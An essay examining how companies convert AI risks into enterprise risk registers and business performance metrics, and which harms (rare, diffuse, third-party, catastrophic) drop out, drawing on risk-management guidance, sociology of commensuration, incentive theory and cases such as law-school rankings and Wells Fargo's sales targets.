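# What gets dropped when AI risk must be expressed in business performance metrics

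## How companies turn a risk into a performance figure

In enterprise risk management, a company lists the events that could keep it from meeting its goals, estimates how likely and how costly each one is, and decides which deserve money and attention. Consultants and standard-setters now advise companies to treat the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) the same way. When a company sets its budget, it then has to weigh a chatbot that misinforms customers or a hiring tool that turns away qualified applicants against a late supplier or a burst pipe. To compare them, it needs a figure for each, and the obvious source is the numbers it already uses to judge its business, such as revenue, costs and fines. Some harms convert easily into these numbers while others hardly convert at all, and the details of the process determine which ones are left out.

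### From objective to indicator

*Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), a widely used framework, treats risk management as part of choosing and carrying out a strategy. It comes from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a private body funded by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. Under one of its twenty principles, a company should identify risks that affect "the performance of strategy and business objectives". US federal guidance similarly defines risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". Under either wording, an organisation considers a harm because of its effect on the organisation's own aims, so a harm that affects none of them has no obvious place in the process. Those aims can be broad, since COSO also wants boards to check that a strategy fits the company's mission and core values, which may include fair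 treatment of the public.

The board and senior executives begin by setting a risk appetite, which is the kinds and broad amount of risk the company will accept in pursuit of value. A risk tolerance is narrower and usually measurable. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses email as an example. The appetite might be that email works for most of the day, and the tolerance might be that no outage in core hours lasts longer than five minutes. The guide covers cybersecurity, and NIST has a separate framework for AI, but the guide explains in detail how companies report a technical risk from a single system up to the board.

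To turn a risk into a performance figure, companies use a risk register, a list with one row for each risk. In the NIST template, each row contains a description, a category, a likelihood, an impact, an exposure rating that combines likelihood and impact, the planned response and its cost, an owner and a status. The owner is accountable for keeping the risk within the company's limits.

Companies can score risks in words, such as "low" and "high", or in numbers. One sample register in the guide multiplies likelihood by impact, each rated from 0 to 1, to get the exposure. A ransomware attack on the financial systems scores 0.9 on both, for an exposure of about 80%, and the response costs $3.7 million. The theft of a computer from the reception area scores 0.75 for likelihood but only 0.1 for impact. Its exposure is 7.5%, and the company accepts the risk and spends nothing.

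Companies then use two kinds of figure to track what happens. A key performance indicator (KPI) shows a company whether a unit or manager is meeting a business goal. A key risk indicator (KRI) is meant to warn that a risk is growing. *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* (Beasley, Branson and Hancock, 2010), commissioned by COSO, gives the example of customers who buy on credit. Last quarter's unpaid bills are a KPI, because the loss has already happened. The latest financial results of the company's 25 largest customers can serve as a KRI, because they may show trouble before anyone misses a payment.

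Beasley and colleagues derive each key risk indicator (KRI) from a profit goal. Management sets an objective such as higher earnings, picks initiatives to reach it, asks what could derail each initiative, and only then looks for an indicator. In one of their examples, a buffet restaurant chain watches petrol prices because families with less to spend eat out less. Each indicator has a trigger point, fixed in advance, at which managers must act. Beasley and colleagues count it as a merit that managers are then less likely to be "distracted by other information" with less bearing on the company's objectives. This is sensible for a restaurant chain, but it also means that the method filters out, by design, whatever does not bear on those objectives.

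### Guidance that asks for a business link

In Security MEA's *Building Effective Risk Monitoring in AI Governance Programs*, Lauren Kornutick of the advisory firm Gartner describes key risk indicators (KRIs) as a specialised subset of key performance indicators (KPIs) and says that the most effective ones have "a clear and defensible link to business outcomes". The outcomes Kornutick names are stakeholder trust and regulatory compliance, so a KRI need not be directly tied to revenue, though there is often an indirect link. In this account, a spike in privacy incidents matters because it can be an early sign of falling trust and then lost sales.

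Gartner's *Use Outcome-Driven Metrics to Mediate GenAI Risks* advises security teams to prepare business-facing metrics before they speak to a board about generative AI. The teams and executives then agree on a level of protection at a stated cost. Gartner says one advantage of these agreements is that they replace estimates of likelihood and impact with "measurable, observable results". This is an improvement where results are frequent enough to observe. Gartner analyst Sicular writes in *Governance essential to balance AI risk and value* that "AI governance starts with the outcomes that support business goals", and that a pilot project should prove its value to the business rather than its accuracy.

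These recommendations come from a consultancy and do not show how many companies follow them. Walther, a visiting scholar at the Wharton business school, claims that organisations have measured AI "almost exclusively" by efficiency, cost savings and revenue, but offers no data. The public guidance is more moderate. Quinn and colleagues encourage organisations to "quantify risk in financial terms wherever feasible", but accept that numbers are not always possible and that verbal ratings suit intangible effects. COSO has kept adding to its advice. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) offers companies "starter metrics", and RSM's *COSO issues guidance on GenAI, governance and decision confidence* (2026) reports that COSO also published new documents on corporate governance and enterprise risk management.

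### One row of a register: wrong refund advice

Suppose an online retailer runs a customer-service chatbot that answers 500 refund questions a day. The retailer and all its figures are invented. The steps follow the guidance, but the example adds the indicator and its tolerance to the usual columns.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | The company changes its refund rules, nobody updates the text from which the chatbot answers, and the chatbot gives wrong advice for weeks, so that the company pays refunds it does not owe and loses customers |
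| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Likelihood | 0.4 in a year |
| Impact | $100,000 |
| Exposure | $40,000 a year |
| Response | Mitigate: staff read 300 refund conversations a week, at $15,000 a year |
| Indicator | Share of those conversations in which the advice contradicts the current rules |
| Tolerance | Yellow at 1%, red at 2% |

The description is long because a usable entry has to give a cause, an event and a consequence for the company. Quinn and colleagues point out that nobody can analyse a statement like "I'm worried about floods". The head of customer service owns the risk, rather than the engineers who maintain the chatbot, because that manager controls the staff who would check the answers and has to explain the refund bill.

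The owner estimates the likelihood from the company's record. Its written help pages fell behind its refund rules in two of the past five years, which suggests an annual likelihood of 0.4.

The impact takes more work to estimate. If one refund question in ten concerns the changed rule, the chatbot gives 50 wrong answers a day, or 2,000 over the 40 days before anyone notices. Half of them promise a refund that the rules do not allow, and the company honours those promises at $60 each, for a cost of $60,000. The other half wrongly deny customers a refund. One in ten of these customers complains and gets the refund after all. Handling the 100 complaints costs $3,000, and the complainers who take their business elsewhere cost another $10,000 in lost profit. Legal advice and a review of old conversations add $27,000, bringing the total to $100,000.

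The remaining 900 customers believe the chatbot and take no further action. Together they lose $54,000, which is not counted in the impact score because the company keeps the money.

Multiplying likelihood by impact gives an exposure of $40,000 a year. Many companies would use a grid instead. On a five-by-five grid, a likelihood between 20% and 50% might score 3 and a loss between $75,000 and $500,000 might also score 3, which makes 9 out of 25, or "moderate". (Grids bring errors of their own, and these matter most for very large losses.)

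The owner can now choose among the four standard responses: accept the risk, transfer part of it, for example to an insurer, mitigate it, or avoid it by switching the chatbot off for refund questions. Weekly reading would catch the error and allow a fix within 10 days instead of 40. That would cut the impact to $25,000 and the exposure to $10,000, so the owner can justify the request for money by showing that spending $15,000 a year saves an expected $30,000.

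The indicator has the defensible link that Kornutick asks for. A wrong answer costs the company $50 on average, so each percentage point of wrong refund advice, or five answers a day, costs it $250 a day. In the scenario, the share jumps to about 10%, or 30 of the 300 conversations, and the indicator turns red at the first weekly reading. The chatbot then hands every refund question to staff. The department's existing KPI, the share of conversations that the chatbot closes without human help, would not have revealed the problem. It might even have improved, since a conversation counts as closed when the customer accepts a wrong refusal.

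Risk officers then collect the registers of all units and convert them to a common scale, because a "high" in one unit may be a "moderate" in another. They merge similar entries and pass the most important ones up. Quinn and colleagues observe that different kinds of risk, such as staff turnover and disaster recovery, are hard to compare, so companies often translate them into financial impact. This covers direct costs, the cost of a damaged reputation and the financial side of damage to the organisation's mission. Money is not the only measure in their sample company-wide register, which also has separate columns for reputation and mission, rated in words. They also allow a company to set a minimum exposure below which a risk stays off the register, but warn against arbitrary omissions.

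The invented retailer merges the refund row into a larger entry for customer-service errors worth $600,000 a year, and the directors see one yellow square. In the colour scheme that Beasley and colleagues describe, green means that the company is on target to meet its plan, yellow that it is in some danger of missing it, and red that it is missing it. A director who reads the square correctly learns how the plan is doing but nothing about the 900 customers.

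### Why managers want the figure

Managers still have good reasons to insist on a number. COSO notes that "every risk could be considered a request for resources," and an executive with money for three of ten proposals has to rank them. Without a common measure, the ranking tends to depend on who argues best or what was in the news last week. Quinn and colleagues list overconfidence and the pull of vivid recent events among the biases that distort risk assessment. An explicit estimate does not remove either bias, but colleagues can check it. Anyone at the retailer who doubts that only one wronged customer in ten complains can challenge that figure and redo the calculation.

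Figures also let a company hold people to account. Beasley and colleagues want indicators that can be compared across time and between business units, and that promptly show how well each risk owner is performing. A manager who has agreed to a 2% limit cannot easily explain away a reading of 4%. By fixing the trigger in advance, the company also decides what it will do before anyone has a reason to play down the problem.

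A risk without a figure is also easy to ignore. Gartner compares executives and their security staff to a car owner and a mechanic. The owner needs the expert but suspects that some of the work is unnecessary. A safety team that can only say that wrong advice is bad for customers will often lose to a sales team with a forecast. A business metric can protect both the company and other people when their losses rise and fall together. The $30,000 saving at the retailer pays for weekly checks that also protect the 900 silent customers, even though their losses never entered the calculation.

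In their guidance, Beasley and colleagues warn that a poorly designed indicator can create a false sense of security. They add that a company typically has no internal data on risks it hasn't faced before, and suggest outside sources such as industry loss registries. But the method they recommend for finding an indicator starts from a loss the company has already suffered and works back to its causes.

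### Four kinds of harm that fit badly

The refund risk suits the procedure because it happens often enough to count, and the company bears most of the cost and can afford the worst case. Harms that lack one of these features are harder to enter in a register. The examples here are again invented, but they resemble common worries about AI.

A company's own records will usually contain no cases of a rare harm. Medical triage software might misread an unusual combination of symptoms in one patient out of several million and send that person home to die, and its maker would have no case on file for years.

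A diffuse harm is spread over so many people, or so much time, that each loss is small or hard to trace. An example is the $60 that each of the 900 customers lost without complaining.

A third-party harm falls on people other than the company, its investors or its customers. When a fraudster uses a voice-cloning product to impersonate a pensioner's grandson, the pensioner may never have heard of the company that made the product.

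A company could not come close to paying for a catastrophic harm, such as a model helping someone release an engineered virus that kills many thousands of people.

A single harm can be of several kinds. The release of the virus, for example, would also be rare, and nearly all of its victims would be third parties.

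## Commensuration: putting unlike harms on one scale

When a company scores an engineered virus and a late supplier on the same scale, it treats them as larger and smaller amounts of one thing. Sociologists call this commensuration, which *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines as "the comparison of different entities according to a common metric". The metric can be money, points on a grid or places in a league table. Companies that keep a risk register do this twice. The owner of a risk combines lost customers, legal fees and staff time into one impact score, and risk officers later put all units' scores on a shared scale.

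Commensuration turns qualities into quantities. A data leak and a rude chatbot are different kinds of harm, and a manager would ask different questions about each. Once the leak is valued at $400,000 and the rudeness at $10,000, the leak is just forty times as large. Anything that does not affect the dollar figure drops out of the comparison, which is much of the attraction for a board with 200 risks to consider. The historian Porter (2008), in *Making Things Quantitative*, describes quantification as "the imposition of new meanings and the disappearance of old ones". At the invented retailer, one of the customers whom the chatbot wrongly refuses might be a student who then cannot pay the phone bill. The retailer's accounts would show a little lost profit if the student stopped shopping there, and nothing otherwise.

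Espeland and Stevens also analyse commensuration as "a mode of power". Whoever picks the unit decides in advance which differences will count, and the arithmetic that follows looks neutral. Nobody at the retailer had to argue that 900 customers could do without their $54,000, because that money wasn't counted and so never came up for discussion.

### Measurement, prices and incomparable values

Measurement is broader than commensuration. The psychologist Stanley S. Stevens (not one of the two sociologists above) defined it in 1946 as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules", which shaped the theory of measurement for decades, according to the Online Encyclopedia Philosophy of Nature. This definition includes commensuration, but most measurement deals with one property of one thing, as when the retailer's staff find that 10% of refund answers are wrong. Valuing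 each percentage point at $250 a day is commensuration, because the retailer can then compare wrong answers with a burst pipe. *A Sociology of Quantification* (2008), by the same two sociologists, distinguishes numbers that only mark things, such as the number on a football shirt, from numbers that commensurate them.

Pricing is commensuration in money, but a company can also commensurate without prices. If its managers refuse to put a dollar value on a death but score its impact 5 out of 5, they have still rated it equal to any fine large enough to score 5.

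Philosophers also ask whether some values are incomparable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes this from the lack of a common unit. People often rank things without a unit. For example, a director can judge that a patient's death is worse than the theft of a computer from reception without an exchange rate between the two.

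Sociologists leave the philosophical dispute open and study how people come to treat things as comparable, or refuse to. They treat incommensurability as a claim that people make and have to defend. Espeland followed one such claim in *The Struggle for Water* (1998). In the 1970s federal planners wanted to build the Orme Dam in Arizona, which would have flooded much of the Fort McDowell reservation, home to a Yavapai community. The planners could price the land, but the Yavapai said it was not for sale at any price. They voted down a buyout in 1976 and opposed the dam until the government abandoned it in 1981.

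### What a ranking did to law schools

People change their behavior when they know they are being measured, which sociologists call reactivity. The best-known study of it concerns American law schools, which *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year with a formula that includes reputation, entrants' test scores and graduates' jobs. Espeland and the sociologist Michael Sauder reported on it in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and then in a book, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), which draws on more than 200 interviews with deans, other administrators and students. When they began the research, the rankings were still new enough that long-serving staff could describe their schools before and after the rankings started, as Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder (2021) recount in *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification*, an interview about the study.

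Espeland and Sauder explain the effects by two mechanisms, self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration. In the first, a school slips a few places, perhaps by chance, and strong applicants take this as a sign of decline and go elsewhere. The next class then has lower test scores, which count in the formula, so the school slips again. In the second, the magazine applied one formula to every school, including those that set out to train lawyers for public service, so a difference in mission showed up as a lower rank.

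Schools moved money and effort towards what the formula counted. The Russell Sage Foundation, which published the book, reports that admissions officers felt pressure to take applicants with high test scores over others with better credentials in other areas, and that many schools shifted career-services staff towards tracking graduates' jobs. Some schools placed applicants with low scores in part-time programmes, whose students the formula did not then count. Sauder recalls in the interview that associate deans knew colleagues who had lost their jobs because of low numbers.

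Statistics also suggest that rankings affect schools, which matters because worried administrators could exaggerate the effects in interviews. Sauder and Lancaster (2006), in *Do Rankings Matter*, used data from 1996 to 2003 and found that a school's rank affected both who applied and whom the school admitted. They conclude that rankings help create differences between schools by magnifying small and "statistically random" distinctions.

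The deans knew that rank was a poor guide to quality, and at first they resisted the rankings. Espeland says they failed because they couldn't control who applied, and applicants were reading the rankings. According to Sauder, deans could talk at length about what was special in their schools, but their audiences had fixed on the single number. A company's safety team may be in a similar position if the people who set its budget look only at a dashboard.

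The parallel is loose, though. Law schools faced a public ranking that outsiders compiled, and one school could rise only if another fell. A company writes its own register and can add a column whenever it likes. Espeland would now also change the original account, which she thinks underplays how far numbers help to produce the thing they measure. (Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target, covers a narrower part of the same ground.)

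### Distrust and blame

*Trust in Numbers* (1995), a history, offers one explanation for why organisations adopt numbers so readily despite how much they lose. It traces strict quantification to the weak position of experts whom outsiders distrust. These experts can't rely on their own judgement as trusted experts can, so they turn to rules that leave them little discretion, because a hostile critic can then check that they followed the rules.

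The US Army Corps of Engineers is the book's main American case. A 1936 law allowed federal flood-control works only if the benefits exceeded the costs, and for some years the Corps calculated benefits fairly loosely. When railways, electricity companies and rival agencies began to attack its projects, federal officials developed increasingly uniform rules for the calculation. British actuaries in the 1850s were trusted more. When a parliamentary committee wanted fixed rules for judging whether insurance companies were sound, the actuaries replied that the job required an experienced actuary.

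Gartner's comparison of executives with a suspicious car owner fits this history well. A board that knows and trusts its safety engineers might pay for a test on their word, but directors who meet the same engineers twice a year and suspect them of overstating the danger will ask for a figure. This demand reflects how little the two groups know each other, and the directors would make it even if they learned nothing new from the figure.

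Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, puts more weight on blame. His book *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) argues that organisations have come to manage the risk to their own reputation alongside the original risk. A register helps protect that reputation because, after an accident, the company can show that the risk had an owner, a score and a date of last review, whether or not the score was any good. Staff who expect to defend themselves later have reason to prefer a documented procedure to a judgement they would be personally responsible for. The book is a short polemic that argues from examples, so it does not establish how common this motive is.

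### A regulator that stopped short of full standardisation

Some closer evidence comes from banking. For *The Incommensurables*, Kempeneer and Van Dooren (2019) interviewed risk experts at four Belgian banks, their consultants and European Central Bank (ECB) officials, 32 interviews in all, to study how the ECB built its stress test. The test projects how much capital a bank would have left after three years of crisis, as a share of its risk-weighted assets. The 2014 results reduced each bank to a few percentages. In the crisis scenario, AXA Bank Europe's capital ratio fell from 14.7% to 3.4% and Belfius's from 13.5% to 7.3%.

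The ECB gave up much accuracy to make about 130 banks comparable. It assumed that no bank would sell assets or change its business during the hypothetical crisis, although real banks would. An ECB official explained that this hid how trouble at one bank would spread to others, and such spillovers had been a large part of the 2008 crisis. Every bank faced the same scenario, which another official compared to "putting the same weight on different bridges". Caps and floors kept the results from differing too much. One bank's risk expert complained that these limits made no economic sense and that the bank could not count extra insurance it held.

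In the test, the ECB let each bank calculate its losses with internal models, used its own results as a benchmark, and allowed banks to argue that an asset was riskier or safer than it looked. A mortgage, for example, carries less risk in a country where borrowers still owe the debt after giving up the home. The ECB could have run the whole test with its own models, which would have left banks no room to make their results look better.

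Interviewees gave several reasons. Officials thought that banks understood their own risks better and should keep the skill of modelling them. They also worried that if everyone used one model, an error in it would affect everyone at once. The ECB wanted the detailed data that banks had to supply, some 395,000 data points by one banker's count. A bank's risk expert suspected that supervisors feared taking all the blame if they alone calculated a good score for a bank that then got into trouble.

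That remark fits Power's argument, although it is a banker's guess about supervisors. It also complicates the argument, because here officials avoided a standard procedure for fear of taking full blame for a number they fully controlled.

Kempeneer and Van Dooren conclude that the ECB kept "incommensurable" categories because they were useful. The results could still be compared, though, because every bank ended up with a percentage. The ECB only tolerated different ways of reaching it. A consultant described a drawback of this flexibility, saying that banks had been "playing with these models to go around the rules", and saw regulators moving back towards simpler, standard models. Opinion is still divided on full standardisation. A Systemic Risk Centre paper on stress-test design (2026) recommends several scenarios instead of one, and separate models for banks and supervisors.

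### From a common unit to a missing harm

Critics of business metrics often move quickly from the fact that companies use a common unit to the conclusion that they neglect whatever does not fit it. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A company needs a common unit to divide its budget among risks.
2. Some harms have no accepted conversion into that unit.
3. The company cannot compare a harm that it has not converted.
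4. A harm that the company cannot compare loses out when it allocates money and attention.

Companies do not always need a common unit. Even the sample register from Quinn and colleagues describes reputation and mission in words rather than figures. Companies also spend money on fire exits without ranking them against anything, because the law requires them. Managers face pressure to use one figure mainly when they have a fixed budget and more proposals than it will cover. This is common, and it may be the usual situation for a new safety test that no law requires.

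A harm can have a conversion into money that some institutions use and many people reject. One example is the death of a patient whom the triage software sent home. US government departments routinely value a small reduction in many people's risk of death, at a rate that works out at more than $10 million for each death prevented, and the software's maker could use that figure. In their book *Priceless* (2004), Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling reject this kind of pricing altogether, arguing that it is wrong to weigh lives and health against economic gains.

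In other cases, nobody has yet done the work of building a conversion. Kempeneer and Van Dooren stress that making things comparable takes effort, and that whole agencies and industries exist to do this work. Before the financial crisis, European supervisors treated banks in different countries as too dissimilar to compare uniformly. After the crisis, they found the money and staff to do so. A conversion may therefore be missing because an organisation has not been willing to pay for it.

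The loss to the retailer's 900 customers does not fit the argument, because it was already in dollars. The retailer could have multiplied $54,000 by the likelihood of 0.4 and entered $21,600 a year in a second column, but it left the loss out because the money belonged to somebody else. A company that adopts a common unit therefore makes two separate choices: which unit to use and whose losses to count. Either choice can leave out a harm, and a better unit will not restore one that was left out because of whose loss it was.

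People can compare harms without converting them to a common scale, but it takes more effort. A director can rank a death above a stolen computer without putting a number on either. A spreadsheet, however, sorts only the cells that contain numbers, so a harm described in words reaches the top of the list only if someone in the meeting speaks up for it. That may not happen when there are forty entries and an hour to discuss them.

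The evidence is divided on whether such harms then lose out. The law schools gave good qualities outside the formula less weight relative to test scores. But the Yavapai won by refusing the scale, and an outright legal ban can protect people better than any score. The Yavapai could vote, campaign and attract public sympathy, and the banks that kept their own models held data that the ECB wanted. The retailer's customers have no comparable power, since most of them do not know that the chatbot misled them. Nor do the people a future virus might kill, who cannot organise because nobody knows who they are.

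The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that harms outside the common unit are likely to lose out in companies where the ranking actually decides the budget and where no law or person with the power to object protects against those harms. Critics usually draw a broader conclusion from it. Neither the law-school research nor the stress-test study was designed to measure how many companies fit that description.

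### When numbers help the people left out

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis, unlike its critics, think it makes harms harder to miss. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, has argued since *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000) that people judge risks badly without numbers, because they fear whatever they can easily picture and overlook dull, widespread harms. On this view, an official who has to add up the effects of a decision is more likely to notice those harms, because the method requires looking for them.

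Lead in petrol is a common example. Each child who breathed the fumes was harmed slightly, and no parent could trace the harm to a particular refinery. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency put a dollar value on the expected benefits of removing about 90% of the lead, including savings on medical care and remedial schooling. The benefits far exceeded the cost to refiners, which strengthened the case for a rapid cut.

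Ackerman and Heinzerling, writing with Rachel Massey, draw a different lesson from the same history in *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions* (2005). They argue that regulators first restricted lead in the 1970s, before anyone could reliably quantify the benefits, and that a cost-benefit test then would probably have stopped them. Both accounts can be right, because numbers helped once researchers had the data, but insisting on them a decade earlier would have done harm. AI is new and has a short record of harm, so regulating it now is more like regulating lead in the 1970s.

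Numbers can also shift power towards outsiders. Espeland observes in Ossandón and colleagues that law-school rankings meant deans could no longer ignore the choices of applicants, who had been among the least powerful people involved. The powerful can also avoid scrutiny by claiming to be unique. Before the 2008 crisis, each country supervised its own banks, on the grounds that national authorities were closer to them and could understand them better. Critics later accused those authorities of protecting the banks. A consultant told Kempeneer and Van Dooren that an early European stress test left so much to national discretion that nobody believed it, and some banks that passed it later failed. An AI company that calls a harm too complex to measure may be right, but it may also prefer not to know.

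This is a strong case for counting harms but a weaker one for counting them in business performance metrics, because a public cost-benefit analysis covers far more people than a company's accounts do. The flood-control law of 1936 required officials to count benefits "to whomsoever they may accrue". That rule would include the retailer's customers from the start, along with the pensioner whom a fraudster deceives with a cloned voice. A company that counts only harms linked to its own revenue, costs or fines uses the arithmetic of cost-benefit analysis without this rule about whom to include.

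## What happens to work on risks that carry no target

People can still work on a harm that a company's figures leave out. An engineer at the invented retailer may worry that a stalker could talk the chatbot into revealing a customer's home address. This has never happened and isn't listed in any register, but the engineer can still spend Friday afternoons testing for it. Once the company starts to reward something else, such as a lower rate of wrong refund advice, the engineer is under pressure to spend the time on that and may drop the tests, much as law schools moved money towards whatever the ranking formula counted.

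Economists have a standard model of this shift. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) covers how an employer should pay someone with several duties when the employer can measure only some of them. In one example, a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. The teachers may work harder, but they may also drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and clear writing. Earlier models gave workers a single task, so pay could affect only how hard they worked. With several tasks, pay also affects how they divide their attention.

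### A team with two risks

Suppose the retailer's chatbot team divides its effort between wrong refund advice, which has an indicator, and leaked addresses, which have none. Call the effort on refund advice t1 and the effort on leaks t2. The team cares equally about both risks, so each unit of effort on either one gives it satisfaction worth 1. The company then adds a bonus of b for each unit of t1. Effort also has a cost in fatigue and lost time, and the team picks the t1 and t2 that maximise

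t1 + t2 + b·t1 − [(t1² + t2²)/2 + 0.5·t1·t2]

The squared terms make each extra hour on a task more tiring than the last. The final term makes the tasks compete, because the more the team does of one, the more an extra hour on the other costs. The team adds effort to each task until the last unit costs exactly as much as it brings in. This gives two first-order conditions:

Refund advice: 1 + b = t1 + 0.5·t2

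Leaked addresses: 1 = t2 + 0.5·t1

The bonus appears only in the first condition, but it raises t1, which also appears in the second. The solution is t1 = (2 + 4b)/3 and t2 = (2 − 2b)/3.

| Bonus (b) | Effort on refund advice (t1) | Effort on leaks (t2) | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The team works harder as the bonus rises, and refund advice really improves. The team still cares about leaks as much as before. But with a bonus of 1, it is so busy with refund work that the strain of even the first hour on leaks would equal the value the team places on that hour. The directors see only the better refund figures.

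The result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. If the 0.5 in the cost were zero, t2 would stay at 1 whatever the bonus. If it were −0.5, work on one task would make the other easier, and a bonus of 1 would raise t2 from 2 to 2.67. The tasks could help each other this way if the team looked for both problems by reading the same conversations, but this is less likely if testing for leaks takes separate tools and skills.

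Companies with conscientious staff have the most unmeasured work to lose, because a team that cared nothing about leaks would do no work on them with or without a bonus.

### Weaker bonuses and separate jobs

An employer cannot reward work that it cannot measure, but it can lower the bonus for competing work. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus on the measured task, which shrinks as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable to the employer. Suppose the retailer can measure refund work exactly and gains 1 from each unit of effort on either refund advice or leaks. The best bonus is then 0.5, half of what the retailer would pay if refund advice were the team's only job. If each unit of effort on leaks were worth 2 to the retailer, the best bonus would be zero.

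However, the formula uses the employer's own gain. If the retailer loses nothing when a stalker finds a customer, it gains nothing from work on leaks, and its best bonus is 1, at which the team stops working on leaks. The advice to weaken incentives therefore protects other people only when the company already has some reason to value their safety.

In some cases the best contract has no bonus. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finished on time, but can't easily measure the builder's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, and the builder can shift effort freely between speed and care, any bonus for speed does more harm than good. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer this as one reason so many people earn a fixed wage, even when their employer can measure part of their work well.

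Their other remedy is to split the jobs, so that one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure, under strong incentives, and another does the rest, under weak ones. An AI company would have a separate safety team on fixed pay look for rare harms, instead of leaving that work to product engineers who have launch targets and must do it in their spare time. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks. The engineers who build a chatbot decide what customer data it can reach, and another team's tests cannot fully make up for a careless choice.

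Splitting the jobs can also move the problem up a level, to whoever decides how many people each team gets. An executive whose bonus depends on refund costs or revenue faces the same pressure when dividing headcount as the original team did when dividing its time.

*Performance*, a practitioner's guide to using risk measurements, suggests judging staff by whether they complete work that finds and reduces risks, rather than by the risk score. Staff then gain nothing from optimistic estimates. But the number of completed tests is also a metric, and a team under pressure could raise it by doing the easy tests first.

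### When the figure itself goes wrong

In the worked example, the refund indicator stays accurate throughout. Goodhart's law concerns a different failure, in which a measure stops tracking its goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's original statement that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody uses it for control. Goodhart had monetary policy in mind, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later extended the idea to measures in general, according to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

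Even honest engineers at the retailer could improve the indicator without making customers any better informed. If they retrain the chatbot to give vaguer answers, fewer answers will contradict the refund rules.

Goodhart's law does not apply equally in every case. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews mathematical work that separates cases in which pushing on a measure keeps helping from those in which it stops helping or does harm. Chasing the most extreme scores is useful if they come mostly from very good work, but it selects for error if they come mostly from large errors in the measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which pushing on a measure does harm, without earlier work's assumption that the errors are unrelated to the goal.

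Gaming is the deliberate manipulation of a figure to look better. At the retailer, staff could fill the weekly sample with easy conversations. An audit can catch this, but it would find nothing wrong with the team in the worked example, whose figures are honest.

### Wells Fargo's sales targets

The US bank Wells Fargo pressed its branch staff to sell existing customers more products, such as savings accounts and credit cards. The target was eight products per customer, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *What AI Can Teach Us About Designing Better KPIs*. Staff gamed the target extensively. They forged signatures and opened accounts without customers' consent, as the bank admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, describes an internal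 memo that listed 63 cases of "sales gaming" in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004.

Sales also became a worse guide to what customers wanted, as Goodhart's law would predict. The share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. The bank tracked this funding rate as a check on quality, and from 2010 district managers could lose part of their bonus if their rate fell below 85%. Some employees then also moved customers' money between accounts to make new ones look funded. Consultants later identified about 1.5 million accounts, opened between 2011 and 2015, in which this might have happened. In Arizona, the regional head treated the minimum standard as a reason not to do better, telling a district manager to stay within an 87.5% guideline and mentioning the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded.

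The evidence that sales crowded out other work is less direct, since nobody measured how much time staff took away from serving customers. But the directors found that incentive plans gave sales too much weight relative to service, and that when the bank dismissed people for sales violations, it did not regularly check the effect on customers unless there was clear theft or a specific complaint. The bank did not recognise that faked funding could have cost customers fees until the Los Angeles City Attorney sued in 2015.

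Employees who broke the rules blamed pressure from managers more often than they blamed the bonuses. Some managers called several times a day to ask about sales, and many employees feared losing their jobs. In the worked example, b should therefore include fear of a bad review as well as money. A company that abolishes a bonus but keeps the daily ranking may have weakened the incentive very little.

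Wells Fargo dropped its product sales goals in 2016. By then the funding rate had risen above 95%, after the bank slowed the growth of its goals and policed sales more closely, so the rise can't be attributed to either change alone. The harm to customers eventually cost the bank money. It agreed to the $3 billion settlement in 2020, and the Federal Reserve (2026) lifted a cap on its assets only in 2025. But these costs came many years after the 2004 memo, and a branch manager with quarterly sales goals would not have seen them in the figures.

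### Do people really drop the unmeasured work?

The clearest test comes from five firms in southeastern China that made electronics and clocks. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) offered 126 workers a bonus for output, worth about 40% of base pay, in some periods but not others. They also hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and recorded who had made it, which the managers could not do. Under the bonus, output rose by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%.

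Nearly all of this came from workers on a flat hourly wage, whose output rose 29.0% and whose defect rate rose 97.0%. Workers who already earned a piece rate produced only 3.7% more, with no statistically significant rise in defects, probably because they were close to their limit before the experiment began. Salaried safety researchers are more like the flat-wage group, so a first target might shift their effort considerably, though assembling clocks is very different from testing AI models.

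Most earlier studies had found little or no such trade-off. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because managers in those studies could often see the unrewarded work. In one case, windscreen fitters on piece rates had to redo faulty work at their own expense. An earlier bonus experiment in one of the same Chinese factories found no loss of quality on tasks where managers could see how well the work was done. Work on rare risks would be vulnerable, because a manager may not notice for years that a team has stopped doing it.

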